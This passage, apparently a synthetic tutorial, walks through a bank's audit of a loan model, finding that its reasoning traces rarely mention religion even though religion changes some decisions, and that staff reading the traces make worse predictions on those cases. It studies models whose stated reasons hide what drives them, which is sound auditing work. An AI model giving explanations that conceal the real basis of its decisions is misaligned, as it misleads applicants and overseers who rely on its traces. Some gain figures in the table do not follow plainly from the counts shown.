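**Estimate the effect.** The model approves 90 applicants only in the minority version and 53 only in the majority version, an effect of 3.7 points. With $b = 90$, $c = 53$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is

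$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.012$$

The 95% interval is 3.7 ± 2.3 points, or 1.4 to 6.0. If the model approved about half of all applicants, ignoring the pairing would widen the margin to about 4.4 points.

A verbalisation check compares how often religion changed the decision with how often the traces cite it as a reason. The traces cite religion in 10 of the 143 flips. Religion caused at least 37 of those flips, so the traces cite it in at most 27% of the flips it caused, and possibly in none.

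To find out what a reader could infer, the bank needs to know which individual decisions depended on religion. It reruns both versions of the 143 applications 30 times each, about 8,600 runs in total. Religion shifts the chance of approval by at least 50 points in 40 applications and by at most 15 points in 60. The bank sets aside the other 43. A reader who sees one trace from each remaining application suspects that religion affected the decision in 12 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. Sensitivity is 30%, specificity is 95%, and their product is 0.285.

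**The total effect has a direct and a mediated part.** In the 40 sensitive applications, the minority version raises the chance of approval by 60 points on average. When the bank swaps in the minority sentence but keeps the trace from the majority version, the chance rises by 10 points, which is the direct effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines the mediated effect as the remainder, here 50 points.

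Those two parts add up to the total by definition, so their sum can't show whether the measurements are right. The bank should also measure the mediated effect separately, as Zaman and Srivastava did. Suppose pasting the minority version's trace into the majority version raises approval by 45 points. The 5-point difference means the trace has slightly more effect when the matching sentence is in the prompt. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains the formal versions of these effects. If a trace mentions the original religion, it will contradict the prompt after the swap, so the bank should report such cases separately.

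**Predict unseen cases.** Members of the bank's staff predict the model's decisions on 1,000 new cases, without and then with its traces. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, a gain of 0.30. The bank then divides the cases by what had changed:

| What changed | Cases | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 800 | 650 | 730 | 0.53 |
| Religion only | 200 | 150 | 130 | −0.40 |
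| All | 1,000 | 800 | 860 | 0.30 |

The traces cover debt, so they help staff predict what happens when an applicant's debts change. Staff who read them also come to believe that religion makes no difference, so they make more errors when it does. Overall, the traces improve predictions only because most test cases concern finances.

The bank publishes all these results next to the model's accuracy, along with the number of factors it tested, the edits it rejected and the error rate of any AI judge. If it published only the accuracy and the gain of 0.30, Garcia could not learn that the sentence about his religion can change the decision.
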